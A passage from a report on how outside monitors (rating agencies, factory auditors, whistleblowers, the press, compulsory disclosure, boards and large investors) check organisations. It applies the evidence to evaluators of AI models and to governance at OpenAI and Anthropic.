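Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it, but the difference disappeared after it began charging issuers. S&P's ratings rose by an average of a fifth of a rating category. According to Jiang and colleagues, this lowered the interest rate on the bonds by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year.

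S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. S&P might have been too harsh before, but a general correction would not have been limited to these bonds.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends ratings paid for by issuers as clearer and less biased than the alternatives. It argues that even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, bonds with better ratings defaulted less often. But ratings can rank bonds correctly even if every rating is too high. The ranking may be enough for an investor choosing between two bonds, but an investor deciding whether a bond is safe enough to hold needs to know the actual level of risk.

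Charging investors creates its own problems. Some institutions must set aside more capital to hold riskier bonds, so they benefit when a bond with a high yield also gets a good rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Bias can also come from an agency's owners. Two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P to companies in which these two shareholders had important stakes, and that the difference was greater when the stakes were larger. An investor that owned part of an AI developer and part of its evaluator could create the same problem even if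 it didn't pay for the evaluations.

More competition among rating agencies, which regulators had long wanted, may have made ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that when Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the older agencies' ratings rose, moved less closely with the interest rates that investors demanded, and became less accurate at predicting default. The timing fits the idea that competition caused the decline in quality, but other things were changing in bond markets too.

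Besley and Prat argued that extra newspapers make it more expensive to buy the press's silence, but extra rating agencies can make it easier for an issuer to avoid an honest low grade. An agency that gives one may lose the issuer to an agency that gives a higher grade. Having more AI evaluators would therefore help most if developers couldn't choose among them.

### Factory inspectors

In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Within weeks a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. Western brands rely on such audits to learn how their suppliers treat workers, and a supplier that fails one risks losing orders.

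In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed records from one of the world's largest auditing companies, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared different audits of the same factory, which ruled out the possibility that some kinds of inspector were just visiting worse factories. They also accounted for the tendency of violations to fall with each successive audit.

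The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. When the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, inspectors recorded about 8% fewer, or 5.9. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before recorded 4% fewer. Returning inspectors may be friendlier to the managers, or may check the same things again and miss new ones.

Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses recorded about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two. More years with the company also raised the number recorded, though each added year made less difference, while a graduate degree made no detectable difference. Mixed teams of men and women recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams, and all-female teams recorded nearly as many as mixed teams. This may be because most of the workers were women, and auditors told the researchers in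 interviews that these workers spoke more openly to other women.

The company did not assign inspectors at random. It chose teams mainly by language and availability, and those criteria make serious bias less likely but don't exclude it. Nobody re-inspected the factories, so a longer list of violations could mean that the inspectors noticed more or that they recorded more trivial problems. The re-checks in Gujarat made it possible to distinguish between these explanations.

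The 8% effect of payment is much smaller than the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat, though the two figures measure different things and aren't strictly comparable. Payment may matter less when the payer can't also replace the auditor. The brands in Short's data nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, whereas Gujarat's plants could look for a lenient auditor.

### From smoke to AI models

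Some of an AI evaluator's results, like smoke measurements, can be checked by repeating the test. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks. A second team using the same model, tasks and settings might get 11 or 14, because a model's answers vary between runs, but a result of 30 would raise serious doubts about the first report. Random re-checks could therefore discourage false scores, as long as the developer had to give both teams the same access.

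The evaluator might then conclude that the risk of a serious attack is acceptably low. No law sets a threshold for how many of the 40 tasks are too many, so two honest teams could agree on the count of 12 and still disagree about the risk. In that case, a bonus for accuracy would reward an evaluator for predicting the second team's conclusion, and the safest prediction would usually be the conventional view.

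Vannutelli similarly contrasts Gujarat's readings, which others could easily check, with the work of Italy's municipal auditors, who advise on budgets and use much more judgement. The Italian reform still worked, which is encouraging for AI evaluation. But the latest summary of Vannutelli's study reports that the reform's effects increased with the auditors' expertise. An independent evaluator who doesn't understand the model may therefore be little better than a knowledgeable one who wants to be rehired.

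Credit ratings are judgements too, but researchers can later check them against outcomes, because thousands of bonds come due and some default. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. If an evaluator puts the yearly risk of one at 1 in 1,000 and is right, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99%. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still about 90%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that the estimate was sound rather than far too low.

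Random assignment also needs enough qualified people to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and Italy had more than 150,000 accountants who could serve. Far fewer teams can test the most advanced AI models, and a developer may be a past or future client of all of them. The colleges that re-checked Gujarat's auditors had no such conflict, because the rules barred them from auditing those plants. An AI evaluator asked to re-check a rival's work might hope to win the rival's contract, or fear annoying a developer that both need as a client.

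Changing evaluators frequently would also mean that each new team has to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where a new auditor has much to learn. Short's evidence on returning inspectors is a reason not to let such assignments run indefinitely. Italy's three-year terms, with a new draw at the end, are one compromise.

Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down, but plants only slightly over the pollution limit seldom faced that threat. Those plants did not measurably reduce their pollution even when their auditors began reporting accurately. An AI developer that risks nothing from a bad evaluation might not change its behavior either.

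## Studies of the press, whistleblowers and compulsory disclosure

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that courts had dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case. The cases remain allegations because companies usually settled without admitting guilt.

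The companies themselves revealed 64 of the frauds, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employees | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 14% | 16% |
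| The press | 13% | 23% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% | 6% |
| Customers and competitors | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 3% | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% | 2% |

Shareholders, auditors and the SEC together exposed only about a fifth of the fraud cases, even though shareholders bear the losses, auditors are paid to examine the accounts, and the SEC has a legal duty to protect investors. Large shareholders may have noticed more fraud than they exposed, since an investor who suspects fraud can sell without telling anyone.

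Some of the proportions are less certain than they look. Dyck and colleagues credited the press whenever an article named no other source, so a secret tip from an employee counts as the newspaper's discovery. They inferred 17 of the 22 short-seller cases from a sudden rise in bets against the company's stock.

### Who gains by speaking up

Employees and industry regulators often come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while short sellers have to look for it. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information made a potential whistleblower 15 percentage points more likely to be the one who exposed a fraud. The advantage was no longer statistically detectable when they gave more weight to larger frauds, perhaps because a large enough fraud is worth a long search.

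People with access to evidence of fraud may still be unwilling to report it. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a client's fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out in other ways. More than a third of the employees who reported fraud hid their names. Among those who gave their names, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job.

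Journalists did better. Dyck et al. compared 17 reporters who exposed frauds with 154 colleagues in similar jobs. Within three years, 6% of the reporters had moved to a worse job, against 26% of their colleagues. But the reporters were hardly more likely to be promoted (24% against 22%). A sample of 17 is also too small to say much about the profession.

Employees had a strong financial reason to speak when the fraud was against the US government. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes such a fraud can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. These rewards are most often available in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of the others.

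Judging from the percentages, the healthcare figure rests on about seven of 17 cases. Still, the gap remained when Dyck and colleagues allowed for healthcare's heavy regulation and for differences in the number of management layers at each company. The rewards did not seem to attract baseless accusations, since a smaller share of lawsuits in healthcare turned out to be frivolous. The False Claims Act works much like the bonus in Tirole's model, which makes reporting worth more to the supervisor than silence.

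Protection from dismissal had less visible success. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened legal protection for employees who reported fraud. It also gave independent directors, rather than managers, the power to hire auditors. Auditors' share of exposed frauds then rose from 6% to 24%, while employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. Many rules changed at about the same time, and one group's share can fall simply because another's rises, so the fall in employees' share is weak evidence that the protection failed. The auditors' improvement fits the experiments in Gujarat and Italy, where auditors became stricter once the people they checked could no longer choose them.

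### How much the press finds for itself

Reporters can break a story without having discovered the fraud. Miller (2006), in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, studied frauds that the SEC had acted on between 1987 and 2002. According to CJR's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007), the press reported 75 of the 263 cases, or 29%, before the company or the SEC announced anything. Most of those articles repeated allegations already made by analysts or in lawsuits. Original reporting accounted for just over 10% of all the cases.

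One original story began when Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the San Francisco Chronicle, saw an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices. He called the number and reached a Silicon Valley company that was quietly selling off a line of business while telling the public it was doing well. Greenberg wrote five of the 75 stories, and no other reporter in the study wrote more than one.

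Share prices fell by an average of 12.6% when an article contained new information but hardly moved when it repeated old allegations, evidently because investors had already heard them. But repetition can matter if it reaches people who can act. In the 2000s many companies secretly backdated executives' stock options, pretending to have granted them on a day when the share price was low. *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (2021) compared companies that the Wall Street Journal had named with others whose option grants looked just as suspicious. Lawyers were more likely to sue the companies that the Journal had named, even though anyone could have analysed either group's grants.

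Miller found that reporters favoured companies of interest to many readers and frauds that took few resources to investigate. An obscure company with complicated accounts could therefore escape attention even in a country with excellent newspapers.

### The frauds that nobody finds

Both studies are seriously limited because they cover only frauds that somebody exposed. Suppose 100 frauds leave clues in published accounts and another 100 are visible only to employees. Analysts expose 40 of the first kind, and employees expose 10 of the second. A researcher would find that analysts exposed 80% of the 50 known frauds. That might persuade a regulator to hire more accountants, even though only employees could reveal 90 of the 150 frauds still hidden.

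In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, new auditors, investors and the press examined its former clients much more closely. If these companies had been no more dishonest than others, the extra frauds found among them show how many usually stay hidden. The researchers concluded that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times.

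Another problem with Miller's sample is that it depends on which cases the SEC chose to pursue. *The road not taken*, a study of misreporting that the SEC did not punish, cites evidence of geographic and political bias in the agency's enforcement. An SEC official said in the early 1990s that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press. If so, some frauds are in the sample only because a reporter found them, which makes the press look more effective than it was.

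The studies also omit wrongdoing that a board stops early. They can compare the people who expose a fraud after a company's own controls have failed, but they can't show how often those controls work.

### When the local newspaper closes

Newspapers might deter misconduct even if they seldom expose it, because managers worry about the consequences of exposure. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, tested this using 33 closures of American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015. The closures affected 1,357 factories, shops and other workplaces belonging to listed companies. The study compared the change in federal agencies' penalties at these workplaces, from the three years before each closure to the three years after, with the trend at workplaces elsewhere in the same state.

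After a closure, the number of violations rose by 1.1% and the penalties by 15.2%, which suggests that violations became more serious. The main alternative explanation is that a declining local economy might both close the newspaper and lead companies to cut corners, so Heese and colleagues also looked at closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website whose free classified advertisements took away much of local newspapers' income. The spread of Craigslist had little to do with safety at local factories, yet misconduct rose after these closures too. The increase was concentrated at larger companies and in places with little other local press, as one would expect if reporters had been limiting misconduct.

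These figures count only violations that agencies detected and punished. If a newspaper's stories also helped agencies find cases, some of the misconduct caused by its closure would go undetected, and the true increase would be larger. The percentages also depend on how the researchers' formula treats zeros, since most workplaces have no violations in a typical year, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Measured toxic pollution, which does not depend on anyone being caught, also rose by about 18% at the 862 sites with data.

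Even timid local newspapers can restrain companies. Heese and colleagues cite Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales's account of how the local press was reluctant to criticise the chemical company DuPont, an important advertiser and source of financial support, over an environmental scandal. They also cite a study by John Core, Wayne Guay and David Larcker in which companies did not change executives' pay after critical press coverage. Executives may tolerate some bad press in return for much higher pay.

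### One press release against 210 inspections

In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began sending local newspapers and trade magazines press releases about the worst employers its inspectors found. Regional offices were supposed to issue one whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA did not tell employers about the cutoff, so they could not aim for a penalty just below it.

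*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer with penalties of $41,000 is probably much like one with penalties of $39,000, but is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, where managers were likely to have seen the story.

In Johnson's 2017 draft, inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per visit at workplaces near an employer just above the cutoff than near one just below it. Regional offices did not apply the rule consistently, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 per visit. That is a 73% fall from the 2.36 violations inspectors would otherwise have found.

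The published study estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. The 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but either figure is a large effect for one press release. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year, so a manager may have little reason to expect an inspector but may still read the local newspaper.

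Deaths and serious injuries seem to have fallen too. In the draft, the areas around employers just above the cutoff had 47% fewer inspections triggered by a death or the hospitalization of several workers. The true effect must be smaller, because the cutoff led to press releases for only a few of those employers, and a 47% drop would then mean that each release prevented more accidents than would otherwise have happened.

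*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that publicity about a dangerous employer led nearby workplaces to improve in areas with strong unions but not in areas with weak ones. Johnson's explanation is that the news helps workers demand safer conditions from their own employers. The draft also found no improvement in other industries, even close by.

OSHA's press releases depended on its inspections, because the agency had nothing to publicise until an inspector had visited a workplace and recorded what was wrong. The releases extended the effect of a close inspection to workplaces the inspector had not visited.

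### An investor who supplied the newspapers

In Russia in the late 1990s, managers and controlling shareholders often took assets from companies at the expense of other owners, who could expect little help from the courts. The Hermitage fund, an investment firm run by Bill Browder, owned shares in several large Russian companies. It investigated these abuses and took its findings to the foreign press, including the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal.

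*The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008) studied whether coverage in the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* led Russian companies to reverse violations of shareholders' rights between 1999 and 2002. It estimated that each additional article in either newspaper raised the chance of a reversal by about five percentage points.

Newspapers may prefer to cover the most outrageous cases, which companies might have reversed anyway. The researchers therefore used Hermitage's shareholdings at the start of the period. The fund lobbied reporters about violations at these companies, so those violations received more foreign coverage whether or not they were worse than violations elsewhere. This coverage also made reversals more likely. The method assumes that Hermitage influenced companies only through the press, but the fund also went to court and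 complained to officials.

The coverage seems to have worked partly by damaging companies' reputations abroad and partly by pushing Russian regulators to act. Its best-known target was the state-controlled gas company Gazprom, which had let valuable assets pass to outside firms, some linked to its managers' families. President Vladimir Putin replaced Gazprom's chief executive in 2001, and the company later recovered some of the assets. Putin had his own reasons for wanting control of Gazprom, so the coverage does not fully explain these changes. Russia barred Browder from the country in 2005.

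The Hermitage case shows how a concentrated monitor and diffuse scrutiny can make up for each other's weaknesses. The fund had enough money at stake to justify paying for months of research, but too few votes to force a change. Foreign newspapers had millions of readers and did not depend on Russian companies for income, but would have struggled to do the research. However, Hermitage was one of the shareholders being harmed. A fund that found its company profiting by harming outsiders would not have had the same reason to call a reporter.

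### Making companies publish

Compulsory disclosure does not depend on anyone choosing to speak. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the government first published the figures in June 1989. These figures, known as the Toxics Release Inventory, supplied the emissions data for the studies of activist investors described earlier.

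*Pollution as News* (1995), by James Hamilton, examined the inventory's first publication and found that companies reporting more pollution were more likely to attract press coverage. The shares of listed companies in the inventory fell by more than market movements could explain, and the average company lost $4.1 million in value on the first day. The loss was small for a large manufacturer, but it showed that the figures were new even to investors who followed these companies professionally. Like Tobin's Q, though, the fall in value reflected harm to the neighbours only if investors expected the company to pay for it.

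In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. The fall may have pushed managers to act, but the companies that surprised investors most may also have had the easiest cuts to make.

Part of the reported decline in releases did not reflect a real reduction. A factory generally had to report a chemical only if it used more than 10,000 pounds of it a year, or made or processed more than 25,000. A factory that used 10,100 pounds and released half of it could cut its use by 200 pounds and report nothing the next year, while still releasing almost as much as before. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that such effects could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

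### The surgeons who avoided sick patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. New York's death rate after the surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

A surgeon can lower his death rate by operating better or by operating on healthier people. Suppose he treats 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and ten very sick ones, of whom 20% die, for an average of 3.8 deaths. If he turns the ten away, his published death rate falls to 2%, though his skill hasn't changed. If 40% of those ten then die without surgery, average deaths among the same hundred people rise from 3.8 to 5.8.

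Both states adjusted the scores to allow for sicker patients, but a surgeon who meets a patient knows things the official form leaves out, and can refuse people who look worse in person than on paper. The adjustment also relies on hospitals' own descriptions of their patients, so hospitals have a reason to record every possible illness.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite avoided this problem in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 and followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little influence over who has a heart attack. The researchers then compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

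After publication, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before surgery than similar patients elsewhere. The number of operations rose, but mainly among people who were less ill. Sicker heart attack patients had more heart failure and repeat heart attacks, and their care cost more. One benefit was that very sick patients became more likely to go to hospitals that specialised in such cases. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the reports had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

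Restaurant hygiene grades were for years the favourite example of successful disclosure. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that better data did not support this result. Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced, and as it subsided, illness also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their rules.

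Pressure on inspectors can distort restaurant hygiene grades. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, found signs that Los Angeles inspectors understated the severity of some violations when a restaurant would otherwise have faced a heavier penalty. Diners cannot tell whether an A grade reflects a clean kitchen or a lenient inspector.

### When a better score means better conduct

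Publishing a figure improves conduct when behaving better is the easiest way to improve the figure. A surgeon can improve published results faster by refusing risky patients than by learning to operate more safely, which may take years. A water company can't refuse to serve a town whose water is hard to clean. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found in 2008 that Massachusetts water suppliers that had to mail their test results to customers cut their violations of health standards by 40% to 57%. However, water companies generally collect their own samples and have some freedom over where and when to do it, so they may be able to improve their results without improving the water.

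Any fixed threshold creates an incentive to make small changes that have a large effect on the score. The US government counts a flight as late if it arrives at least 15 minutes behind schedule. In a 2015 study, Silke Forbes, Mara Lederman and Trevor Tombe found that some airlines that paid staff bonuses for a good punctuality ranking misreported the arrival times of flights close to the threshold. Passengers gain almost nothing when a delay falls from 15 minutes to 14, and they gain nothing when only the recorded time changes.

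The best protection is to measure the harm independently of the company, as Dranove and colleagues did by counting all heart attack patients. The air monitors near the factories that New York's pension funds targeted, and the unannounced re-checks in Gujarat, served the same purpose. Publishing more of a company's own figures is a poor substitute, because it may only give the company more numbers to manage.

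Somebody must also be willing to act on the disclosed figures. Publicity about dangerous workplaces had no effect where unions were weak, even though the facts were just as public there. Investors acted on the first toxic release figures, but only to the extent that they expected pollution to cost them money. For disclosure to reduce harm to strangers, a reader such as a regulator, a court or a large group of customers must care about those strangers and have some power over the company.

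### Harms that publicity can and cannot reach

Public pressure is well suited to fixing unguarded staircases. An inspector can see the hazard, and one employer is clearly responsible for it. Thousands of other workplaces have the same problem and can learn from press coverage of the first case. Such staircases also cause enough falls for researchers to check whether publicity reduced them.

Publicity and complaint-based systems both work less well when nobody can tell who caused the harm. If ten factories release the same chemical, each owner can blame the others. The Toxics Release Inventory avoids this problem by tracking how many pounds of a chemical each factory releases, rather than the illnesses that follow. This requires knowing beforehand which chemicals are dangerous.

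Rare disasters are harder still, because a company can have an excellent record until the day of the accident. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. But that rate mostly reflected common accidents such as slips and falls, and a refinery can prevent nearly all of those while its pressure valves wear out. Publishing the rate would probably have reassured outsiders too.

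Overdue repairs, small leaks and broken alarms would have been better warning signs, because they occur often enough to count. But before a company can publish them, it has to record them honestly, and somebody has to know which ones could lead to an explosion. The same difficulty arises with an AI model that its developer uses only internally, because even the developer's staff may not yet know which near misses matter.

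## Boards and large investors at OpenAI, Anthropic and listed AI companies

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. A case like this can show that an oversight mechanism worked or failed once, and sometimes why, but measuring how often it does so would require records of many cases. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so nobody has such records for their boards.

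### Five days at OpenAI

A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI's business. Its directors could dismiss the chief executive, and investors could not vote the directors out. In its operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion on these terms and had no seat on the board.

The board had shrunk from nine members to six during 2023. On Friday 17 November, four of the six removed Altman: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

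Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many staff therefore also stood to lose money if the company collapsed. When talks with the board failed, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would run a new research group at Microsoft.

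On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned. Their letter said Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, signed it. By late Tuesday Altman had agreed to return under a new three-member board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

### What the directors had and had not been told

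In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board that was supposed to approve new models before release. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), a director of OpenAI's nonprofit learned from an OpenAI employee, not from Altman, that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without that approval. If so, the largest investor had itself skipped a safety check, and the directors heard about it by chance.

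Sutskever gave sworn evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in October 2025. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until Altman's friends no longer had a majority on the board. He admitted that he had relied on second-hand accounts for some of his claims.

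Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports that former directors testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk in May 2026. But the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors, it concluded, had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.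 OpenAI published only this summary, and the new board that commissioned the review owed its position to the settlement that brought Altman back.

The main competing explanations are that the directors feared for safety, that they no longer trusted their chief executive, and that rival executives used the board against him. These can overlap, since a director who thinks the chief executive misdescribed a safety review has lost trust in him and also has a reason to worry about safety. The sworn evidence supports a loss of trust more directly than fear of a particular dangerous model.

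### A weak monitor or an effective investor?

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they had little information of their own and few allies. They learned of several problems late or by accident, and relied heavily on two executives, one of whom changed sides within days. The directors gave no evidence to employees, who had to choose between an unexplained accusation and a leader they knew. With documented findings and the support of a few senior managers, the board might have kept enough staff to survive.

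Microsoft's conduct fits the economic theory of large shareholders. It had committed $13 billion, so preventing the loss of even a tenth of that was worth $1.3 billion, which easily justified a weekend of negotiation. Microsoft had no votes on OpenAI's board, so it put pressure on the directors by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. It also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that weekend, "We are below them, above them, around them." If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have kept control of very little.

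But Microsoft had not monitored Altman in the way the models assume. It had no time to investigate the board's accusation before backing him. The theory explains why a large investor would rescue a valuable business from sudden disruption, but it would predict the same rescue if the accusation had been true, as long as Altman's departure threatened the investment.

The two explanations are compatible, and this one case can't show which mattered more. A better-informed board might have persuaded employees even while Microsoft opposed it, or the planned share sale and the job offers might have outweighed any evidence the board offered. Microsoft's offer also depended on the employees, because an investor can't hire away staff who prefer to stay. The case does show that a board's power to dismiss an executive can fail when the people needed to run the company refuse to accept the decision.

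### What cloud companies can see and block

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in AI developers partly by providing computing power. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff found that some contracts gave these investors exclusive rights or a right to be consulted, in addition to the access to confidential information described earlier. A right to be consulted lets an investor object before a decision but not block it. The staff were studying competition, so they did not examine whether the investors used their access to ask about dangerous capabilities.

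Other investors have had something closer to a veto. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors (five on a full board of seven) or the one director elected by preferred shareholders, according to the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The decisions were listed in an unpublished agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether any of them concerned safety.

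Competition law discourages cloud companies from taking a seat on a developer's board. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US law, generally bars the same person from serving as a director of two competing companies. A director from Microsoft could learn OpenAI's plans and use them to help Microsoft's AI business. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director and an investor in other AI companies, left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest.

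After Altman's return, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators in the United States and Europe were examining the partnership. Microsoft said the new board had made enough progress for it to leave. In March 2025 the UK's competition authority concluded that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it.

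Google accepted tighter limits at Anthropic. Court documents reported by the New York Times in March 2025 showed that Google could own at most 15% of the company and had no voting rights, board seat or board observer.

The investors best able to understand an advanced model are often companies that build models themselves. Keeping them off the board protects competition but also excludes some of the few shareholders who could challenge a developer's technical claims. The public may lose little from their absence if they would mainly have argued for faster releases.

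### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. The company's preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
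| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' single Class F share has more votes than all the Class A shares combined, no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Anthropic warned buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use their share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

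Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Together the seven own about a tenth of the company and control just over half of the general vote. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A safeguard that lowered the share price by 1% would now cost each founder about $200 million, but only about $40 million after that gift. Their voting share would let them keep control, but they would have less to lose both from caution and from a mistake that ruined the company.

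The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust fills the other four seats. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that the trust nominates one of these four directors but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. Ortutay expects the founders to control this committee. The trust can therefore replace only three directors by itself, one short of a majority.

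Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over its board, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The exemption thus gives one of the founders a say in how the trust uses that power.

Suppose the trustees believe a model is dangerous, and management plans to release it next week. The trustees have to learn of the plan, understand the evidence and persuade the directors. If the directors refuse, the trustees can replace three of them but need the committee's consent to replace a fourth. The new board must then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus excludes strategy and day-to-day management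 from the trust's authority. The trustees may still succeed informally, since a chief executive who expects to lose may give way earlier. But their formal power is better suited to changing the company's direction over months than to stopping a release within days.

### Choosing and overruling the trustees

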